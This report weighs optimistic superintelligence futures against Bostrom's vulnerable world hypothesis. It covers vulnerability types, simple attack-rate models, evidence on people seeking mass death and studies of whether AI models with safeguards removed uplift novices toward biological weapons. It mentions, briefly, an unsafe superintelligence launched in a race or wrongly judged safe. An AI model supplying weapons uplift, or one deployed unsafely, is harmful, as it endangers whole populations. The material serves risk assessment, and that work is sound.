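# The vulnerable world hypothesis as a test of optimistic futures with superintelligence

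## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says and what it asks of an imagined future

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first acquires far stronger policing or global governance than it has today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea, defined its terms and classified the dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The worry is older, and *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, traces an early version to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

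The hypothesis is relevant to hopeful accounts of life after superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. These accounts often give everyone easy access to expert skill. If that skill extends to building weapons of mass destruction, the imagined world needs some way to keep people from using it, and a reader can reasonably ask what that would be.

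### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees little sign of careful technology policy. Inventors cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

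Bostrom concedes that the urn metaphor is crude. It makes the color of each ball a complete surprise, whereas real technologies give some warning of what they will be like, and some can only arrive after others. Inventions also come from many people working at once for money and fame, rather than from one careful person.

Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might be like. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. A bomb turned out to need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, a case he calls "easy nukes".

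Szilard's first problem is secrecy, because he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Physics departments close, and some of the students they turn away eventually guess the reason. Scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The government can then try to control the ingredients, but civilization can't do without metal, and people hide glass and batteries before the police come for them. Nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what would happen start blowing up cities.

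In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live with informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, society breaks into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. Even then, the knowledge survives and could be used again when industry recovers.

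*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) includes a small calculation that makes this look less far-fetched. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs around 5 cents wholesale, so the energy in a kilotonne is worth roughly $50,000. Nuclear weapons are expensive because that energy is difficult to release, and nobody in 1933 could have known how difficult it would be.

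Nielsen also sketches a planet where the barrier is low and its inhabitants don't know it. The air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and the ground is covered in grains of magnesium with a thin inert coating. Nobody has ever seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen released, so a chemist with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set whole plains alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. His point is that the danger would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood enough to cause it.

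### The hypothesis and its terms

In Bostrom's formal statement, if technological development continues, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely. The one exception is a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is his name for the present world order, or any other with these features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts. This includes acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
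- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** A large population of people and states acts on a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many want money, power, status or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

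The "anarchy" here is partly the familiar lack of any authority above states. Bostrom also applies the term to individuals, since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Societies can live with that failure because one murderer can usually kill only a few people, but they might not survive if one could kill millions.

Bostrom counts an event as civilizational devastation if it kills 15 percent of the world's people, cuts world GDP by more than half for over ten years, or does other harm at least as severe. He notes that 15 percent is more than double the share of the world population killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years.

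Bostrom could have set the bar at human extinction, and he mentions a version of the hypothesis that does. He chose the lower one because he wanted to ask whether the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. People who distrust government surveillance might accept a good deal of it to prevent something well short of extinction.

A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous capability, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or humanity loses the capability again. Humanity can also stabilize the world while the vulnerability stays open, by changing the default condition enough to prevent catastrophe. So civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true.

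### Four kinds of vulnerability

A *Type-1 vulnerability* is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes." The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would be a Type-1 vulnerability. But he thinks civilization would probably be gone within a few years if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

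A *Type-2a vulnerability* is a level of technology at which powerful actors, such as states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that each superpower expected to be able to hit back after an attack. If both sides had instead been able to track submarines easily, and neither could detect a launch, whoever fired first would have suffered relatively little damage. Each government would have had to fear that the other was considering a first strike, and that fear would have given even leaders with ordinary motives enough reason to attack.

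A *Type-2b vulnerability* arises when a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and the world faces a temperature rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

A *Type-0 vulnerability* is a hidden risk that devastates civilization by accident, even though the people involved coordinated well and took ordinary care. Bostrom gives the hypothetical example of a physics experiment that converts the planet into exotic "strange" matter. The chance of this is calculated to be practically zero, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

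Of these, Type-1 and Type-2a matter most for a world with cheap superintelligence. The apocalyptic residual can't use many destructive technologies because few people have the necessary skill and labor. A cheap machine expert that supplied both to anyone who asked would move those technologies toward "easy nukes". Bostrom lists AI among the advances that could lead to Type-2a by recreating the incentives for a safe first strike. In a note, he describes a second route, a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

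The remaining types are less of a challenge to optimistic futures. Type-2b damage builds up slowly, so authorities can punish offenders after the fact and tolerate a few who are never caught. A superintelligence that its makers wrongly believed to be safe could be a Type-0 disaster, but an author who depicts a good life after superintelligence has usually assumed that the superintelligence turned out to be safe.

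The typology may be incomplete. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, proposes a fifth case, in which harmless inventions pile up and come to depend on one another until a small shock can bring down the whole system. Farming, which once required a mine, a blacksmith and draft animals, now relies on satellites, chip factories, futures markets and remote servers. This case involves no black ball and no attacker to catch, and Manheim says better policing would not reduce the risk.

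### Routes to stability

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the distribution of motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He argues that the first two can help in particular cases, but that only policing and governance offer general protection.

Stopping technology altogether would require nearly all inventive activity to end everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint is more promising. Under the principle he calls differential technological development, governments and researchers slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by discouraging research that would make uranium enrichment cheaper. But changing the order in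 which inventions arrive mostly gives people more time to prepare. It doesn't solve a vulnerability that lasts a long time because protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

Changing people's motives may not be enough, because a few holdouts could still cause a catastrophe. If one person anywhere can devastate civilization, shrinking the apocalyptic residual doesn't help unless it shrinks to zero. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of attackers a future black ball would require is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. Halving the residual would therefore bring it below the required number in about 10 percent of cases if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and in about 5 percent if it spans six.

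Motives matter more for Type-2a vulnerabilities, which involve few actors. The ability to launch a first strike safely would be much less alarming between states as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

More specific measures also fall short as general solutions. Censorship does not stop others from rediscovering dangerous knowledge. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are already widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own destruction.

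The two remaining routes, preventive policing and global governance, close what Bostrom calls governance gaps. He defines preventive policing as the capacity to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people whom no threat deters. He defines global governance as the capacity to secure cooperation between states where vital security interests are at stake, even when they have strong incentives to defect. Some vulnerabilities need both, because a government that is able to police its own territory may decline to do so. Bostrom thinks a world with both could withstand most vulnerabilities and safely go on inventing.

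In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up too quickly on the first two routes, and he offers two additions to Bostrom's framework. The first is to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. This depends on forecasting new technologies, which have so far tended to surprise people. The second is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarianism, which he thinks breeds a significant part of it. (Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after her suffering in the Cultural Revolution.) But by the arithmetic above, a smaller residual helps little against a weapon that needs only one user.

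### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom's overall position is much more cautious than the advocacy of total surveillance that press coverage has often attributed to him. His paper does provide some basis for that reading. One of the policy implications it lists is that civilization would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people using readily available materials.

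Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Second, he claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and a stronger world order, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and suppress unpopular beliefs, and that a captured world government could permanently end political progress. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these harms.

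The reason he does give is also narrow. It supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns and to resolve disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation, but it does not support more government in general. Nor does it guarantee good government, since under the hypothesis a single superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would suffice.

### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

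One objection concerns the word "sufficiently" in the formal statement. If it means "far enough to prevent the devastation", the hypothesis amounts to saying that some technology will ruin civilization unless civilization does enough to stop it, which hardly anyone would deny. Survival could also never count as evidence against the hypothesis, because a defender could always answer that the world had exited far enough or that the black ball was still in the urn.

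Several published criticisms are similar to this one. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author contends that state surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with a Type-1 vulnerability, unless the definition of Type-1 "trivially assumes that it is". Manheim argues that even a proof that no black-ball technology exists would not refute the full statement of the hypothesis, because accumulated fragility could still bring civilization down. Ćirković considers the premise that technological development "continues" ambiguous. Nielsen says the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies.

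The best reply is that Bostrom does indicate how far civilization would have to go. In his informal statement of the hypothesis, civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless it adopts "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of preventive policing, global governance or both. Read this way, the hypothesis would be false if humanity could keep inventing indefinitely and survive with ordinary police forces, patchy treaties and good vaccines.

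Many people believe something like what Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis: it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and he regards it as the incumbent view among people who work on advanced technology. The vulnerable world hypothesis would not have a serious rival of this kind if it were true by definition.

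Even after this reply, "unprecedented" is still vague, and the two statements do not quite match. The informal one mentions only policing and governance, while under the formal one a civilization can also exit the default condition by changing the third feature, its motives. These problems are serious for anyone who wants to know whether the actual world is vulnerable, but less serious for someone judging an imagined world, because its author has already chosen the technology and the institutions. A reader can check which features of the default condition that world has given up, and then ask whether the change is large enough.

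### A test for imagined futures

Suppose an author describes a world where invention has continued for decades after superintelligence. People have kept their privacy, states have kept their sovereignty, human beings are as varied as ever, and nothing terrible has happened. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, this outcome is extremely unlikely. The author can still defend the description, either by showing that the world no longer has some feature of the default condition, or by giving a reason to think it contains no open vulnerability.

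From here on, this report uses a procedure to check whether an author has done this. Its terms come from Bostrom's paper, but the paper contains no such procedure, and the questions and verdicts are not his. A *depicted world* is any future described in an essay, scenario, worldbuilding entry or novel.

1. **Does the depicted technology allow mass destruction?** The threshold is civilizational devastation as defined above, whether from one attack or from many. An author need not mention weapons for the answer to be yes. A machine that can make any drug can presumably make poisons, unless something limits it.
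2. **Who has access?** The answer might be everyone, a licensed profession, a few companies or a handful of governments. Access can also be gated, meaning that a provider keeps the dangerous capabilities behind safeguards and checks on users.
3. **What stops the apocalyptic residual?** Possible answers include policing, physical defenses, restricted access and a change in human motives. General prosperity is a weak answer, because it may reduce the number of attackers without bringing it to zero.
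4. **What stops states?** A world may restrain its citizens perfectly and still leave governments with good reasons to strike first or to race.
5. **What does that protection cost, and who controls it?** The costs include lost privacy and lost sovereignty, as well as the danger that someone captures the system and turns it to other ends.

The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A depicted world *accepts policing* if its monitoring and interception are reliable enough to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction. This verdict applies whether human officers or AI systems do the watching, and whether or not the author uses the word "police".

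A depicted world *refuses policing* if its author recognizes the danger, rejects universal monitoring, and relies on something else, which must then prevent catastrophe on its own. The category also includes worlds whose authors argue that no black ball exists, since that is a reason to do without policing.

A depicted world *never faces the choice* if its technology appears to allow mass destruction and its author doesn't explain what prevents it. Such a world would not necessarily fail, since the Friendly World Hypothesis may be correct, but the depiction relies on that hypothesis as an unstated assumption.

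A world that accepts policing may be consistent and still be a miserable place to live, so none of the verdicts rates how good a future is. The fifth question is included for that reason. The procedure also misses some dangers, including Manheim's slow build-up of fragility, because it focuses on people who might attack.

A hypothetical essay describes a town in 2060 where every household owns a superintelligent assistant and a machine that makes medicines from a design file. Illness is rare and nobody has to work. The machine could probably make a pathogen as well, but the essay moves on to the town's music festival without addressing whether the town restricts the machines or accepts the risk.

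The essay could add that the assistants watch what the machines produce, block anything that resembles a weapon and alert the authorities before anyone can use it. If they catch almost every attempt, the town accepts policing, and the reader will want to know who decides what the assistants report and who could change the rules. The essay could instead say that the townspeople have voted against any such monitoring, and that they filter the air in every building and keep a laboratory that can produce a vaccine within a day. The town then refuses policing, and its safety depends on whether the filters and vaccines can cope with the worst thing any household can make. In both versions, the essay would still have to explain what the neighboring governments are doing with their own machines.

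## How few attackers it takes

In the version of the 2060 town that accepts policing, the household assistants catch almost every attempt to make a weapon. Whether that is enough depends on how many attempts there are and how much damage a single success does. A short calculation gives a sense of the scale and shows how strongly the risk depends on each input, though nobody knows the inputs well enough to make a prediction.

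### A simple model

The expected number of successful attacks per year is

λ = N × p × s × (1 − i)

N is the number of people with access to the means of mass destruction, and p is the chance that any one of them tries to use it in a given year. s is the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, and i is the interception rate, the share of otherwise successful attacks that someone stops in time. If attacks are independent and come at a steady rate, the chance of a year without a successful one is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of successful attacks per year and e is about 2.718.

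The numbers here are illustrative. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat can deter, though he doesn't claim to have measured the share. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion has 8,000 such people. Suppose 1 percent of the world population has access, so N is 80 million and includes about 80 of the 8,000. If each of those 80 tries once a decade on average, there are 8 attempts a year, and p, the yearly chance that a given person with access makes an attempt, is one in ten million. If 10 percent of attempts succeed and none are intercepted, there are 0.8 successful attacks a year on average. The chance of no successful attack is then 45 percent over a year and 0.03 percent over a decade.

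To hold the yearly risk near 0.1 percent, the authorities would have to stop all but one in 800 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, or about 99.9 percent. Even then, the risk would add up to nearly 10 percent over a century.

| Change to the example | Successful attacks per year, with no interception | Chance of a year without one | Interception rate needed for a 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
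| No change | 0.8 | 45% | 99.9% |
| Everyone has access | 80 | practically zero | 99.999% |
| One person in 100,000 has access | 0.0008 | 99.9% | none |
| Half as many would-be attackers | 0.4 | 67% | 99.75% |
| Every attempt works | 8 | 0.03% | 99.99% |
| One attempt in 100 works | 0.08 | 92% | 98.75% |

Access makes the largest difference in the table because it can vary the most. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023), written from a skeptical standpoint, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that the spread of biotechnology could enlarge the pool of people that might include someone who wants to kill everyone by thousands or millions of times. Extending access from one person in 100,000 to everyone multiplies N by 100,000, which takes the example from a world that needs no interception to one with 80 successful attacks a year.

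The risk depends on the share of attacks that gets through, so a small change in a high interception rate can make a large difference. Raising the rate from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts successful attacks by a factor of ten, the same factor as going from no interception to 90 percent.

The model also doesn't specify how much damage a successful attack does. In the original example, an attack succeeds every 15 months on average. If the weapon is a pathogen that can devastate civilization with a single release, civilization would last about 15 months on average. If it is a bomb that destroys one city, losing 300 cities would take almost four centuries, which would be dreadful but would leave a long time to respond. With universal access to the bomb, losing that many cities would take less than four years.

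### Why halving the residual helps so little

In this model, halving the number of would-be attackers halves the number of attacks, whereas Bostrom expects it to cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The two results are compatible because Bostrom is estimating the chance that devastation happens at all, while the model is about how often attacks succeed.

Bostrom imagines a new technology that lets an average individual kill at least a million people. He suggests that the number of people each attacker could kill may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Treating each power of ten as equally likely is called a log-uniform assumption. His threshold of 15 percent of the world population is about 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, and 120, 12, two and one in the other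 cases, respectively.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists only if the actual residual is big enough to cause devastation, so the number of attackers required must lie between one and the size of the residual. For a residual of 8,000, that range covers 3.9 powers of ten. Cutting the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the weapon requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, a range of only 0.3 of a power of ten. Dividing 0.3 by 3.9 gives a reduction in risk of about 8 percent, which is within Bostrom's range. For a weapon that kills at least a million people per user, halving a residual of 8,000 would not prevent devastation, because 4,000 attackers are still more than enough.

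The effect of having fewer would-be attackers also depends on whether most attacks are already being intercepted. If one successful attack is enough to devastate civilization, halving the number of would-be attackers in the worked example only raises the chance of surviving a decade from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent. But if interception has already brought the yearly risk down to 0.1 percent, halving their number lowers it to 0.05 percent, which is well worth doing. Bostrom's estimate is therefore a good reason to doubt an imagined future that relies on kinder people alone, but a much weaker objection to one that also has good policing.

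### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

John Sotos used similar arithmetic to ask how long a technical civilization survives once biotechnology becomes widespread. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), he lets E stand for the number of people able to end the civilization and P for the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that the civilization is still there after y years is

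C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

If each of E people has a probability P of ending civilization in any given year, civilization survives y years with probability C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting C(y) to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P) years. The mean is slightly below 1/(E × P). P combines motive, competence and the failure of the police, so E × P equals λ when one successful attack is enough to end civilization.

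If a million people had the ability, the median lifetime would be 700 years if P were one in a billion and seven years if P were one in ten million. Sotos reports that Cooper's earlier model, published in 2013, used a rate of one in ten million per person per year. That matches p in the worked example, but both numbers are assumptions, so the match isn't evidence for either.

To estimate E, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. He arrived at a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology. This result depends on biotechnology eventually giving people in relevant fields the power to end civilization. The count is evidence that many people work in those fields, but not that any of them could end civilization.

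Sotos also offers the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilizations. In the model, half of the remaining civilizations disappear in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one in a trillion trillion is left. He considers this severe enough to be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops life from spreading across the universe.

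### Where the assumptions fail

Both models assume that people act independently and that the rates stay constant, which Sotos acknowledges is a simplification. Bostrom gives one reason to doubt these assumptions. After the first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would have the idea in mind. Attacks would then come in clusters, with longer quiet periods and worse bad years than the average suggests.

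The rates of success and interception can also change for everyone at once. A working recipe posted online raises s for every would-be attacker, and a good vaccine lowers it. An interception rate of 99.9 percent may hold for years, then fall when someone finds a flaw in the system and tells others. But a society that survives its first attack will probably restrict access and watch people more closely, so past rates of successful attack would overstate later ones.

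Multiplying N by p also assumes that people with access are as likely as anyone else to attack. At present they may be less likely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people with the motive rarely have the deep biological expertise and resources needed to build a lethal weapon. Years of training may filter out some dangerous people, and would also give other people time to notice them. A technology that required no training would remove that filter.

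Perhaps the most important weakness is that nobody knows the rate. Suppose there is an even chance that successful attacks come at 1.6 a year and an even chance that they never come, because the weapon turns out not to work. The average is still 0.8 a year, but the chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 50 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if the rate were known to be 0.8. Short lifetimes like those in Sotos's model apply only if the dangerous capability exists.

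### How many people want mass death

Some people want to destroy civilization. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity would solve their problems or fulfill their ambitions. They point to severe depression, delusions and private belief systems as possible causes.

In a group, however, the members usually have to share the motive. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of ideology that could supply it. Some groups believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some radical environmentalists want humanity gone for the sake of other species. One such group, RISE, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. The third ideology is a strong form of negative utilitarianism,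 the view that morality is about reducing suffering, which could make ending all human life seem kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Asahara Shoko, believed it had to bring on the apocalypse. The cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On March 20, 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, its biological program was the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. The program failed repeatedly, but Bleek concludes that this did not dissuade the cult. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), draws on the accounts of key insiders to describe the cult's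 difficulties in making chemical and biological agents.

Aum therefore shows that an organized group can want mass death and keep trying for years. It also suggests that s was very low for biological weapons in the 1990s, even for a group with members and laboratories. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are still the deadliest known biological attack by an individual or small group.

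After Aum's attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those predictions a quarter of a century later. No terrorist is known to have killed thousands of people with such a weapon since the attack. This is only partly reassuring, because even if successful attacks happened at random, averaging one a decade, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in thirty years. The record is also consistent with either a world with few would-be attackers or one with many who lack the means.

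Studies of ordinary terrorism provide indirect evidence. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (Hadshar, 2022) collected rates of terrorist attacks for a range of political and religious movements. Attacks were rare even in movements where some people consider violence justified, and most attackers were not trying to kill everyone. Hadshar treats these rates as one source of evidence to combine with psychological surveys, the monitoring of worrying groups and research on what makes political violence more common.

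Torres's (2016) typology of who might destroy the world also includes "agents of error", who would do it by accident. If a technology can cause devastation through carelessness, p has to include both the apocalyptic residual and ordinary users, who are far more numerous.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorism causing existential harm is extremely low in the near to medium term. Their judgment is as much about today's capabilities as about motives. The evidence supports a residual larger than zero, but it doesn't establish whether one in a million is too high or too low. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers under the same uncertainty. It compares its author's estimate with those of six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, and it calls for better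 evidence.

### Is destruction getting easier?

Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post, he responds to an early version of Bostrom's paper and to people in technology who warn that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He says he has not seen anyone show a data series with this trend for any of these harms. He also worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy, since equally extreme scenarios could be used to argue for less government.

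In support, Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

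A reader commented on the post that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed that many nuclear weapons in eastern Europe stood unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed. This is a fair objection to measuring danger per dollar. But Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon, so the comment isn't evidence of the missing trend.

A better reply is that the vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't need a rising trend. It concerns what some future technology will make possible, and a single discovery could break a flat trend. If nuclear weapons had been as easy to make as in Bostrom's thought experiment, no data from before 1933 would have shown it. There are also signs that skill is becoming less of a barrier in biology, even though deaths from attacks don't reflect this. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention that a relatively small company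 synthesized the horsepox virus, a harmless relative of smallpox, in 2017, and that student teams now do work that only advanced laboratories could do several years earlier.

Hanson's objection is still a good reason to doubt that a black ball is close. It applies less to a world where machines can do the work of a large support team, because the need for such teams is part of Sandberg's explanation for why small actors have not become more destructive.

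## Whether cheap superintelligence would put mass destruction in many hands

If the most destructive weapons have stayed out of reach because they need large support teams, a machine that did the team's work for a few dollars could remove that protection. But thinking is only part of the work. An attacker has to know how a weapon works, plan how to make it, have the practical skill to carry out the plan, obtain materials and equipment, and deliver the weapon to its victims. Failure at any one of these steps stops the attack, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

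Most of the evidence comes from biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls biology the field he worries about most. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, he writes, but they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and there is some hope that computer defenses can keep up. A pathogen spreads by itself, while health authorities have to organize detection, treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people.

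### Knowledge and planning

AI has loosened the first link, knowledge, more than any other. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This skill is no longer limited to the leading companies' models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48 and 61 percent, and a score of 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

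A high score on such a test doesn't mean that a beginner can use the model well. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to large language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But many participants didn't get the best results the models could produce, since the models often did better alone than when a novice used them.

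Anthropic ran a test closer to a real plot, in which participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Some had only the internet, and others had a Claude model with its safeguards off. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important errors. Anthropic then released the model under stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific or technical training develop such weapons. Amodei says that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

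A smaller trial with 2026 models looks more reassuring at first. Reflection AI gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory. Ten used its Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's total score. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

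The trial is too weak to support that conclusion. It had no group working without AI, so it shows how the two models compare with each other but not with an ordinary internet search. It also came from a company deciding whether to release its own product. The participant who did well may matter more than the 17 who failed, because in a world with a Type-1 vulnerability a few capable people could cause mass destruction. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether that person did well because of the model.

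### Practical skill

The largest test of whether AI can teach laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks the participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

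The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent) and got further through most of the intermediate steps.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. It estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, it had only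 about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other people had also expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and 47 experts in biosecurity and virology. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it.

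One explanation for the weak result is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If so, part of the barrier in 2025 was the models' inaccuracy, and that part has been shrinking.

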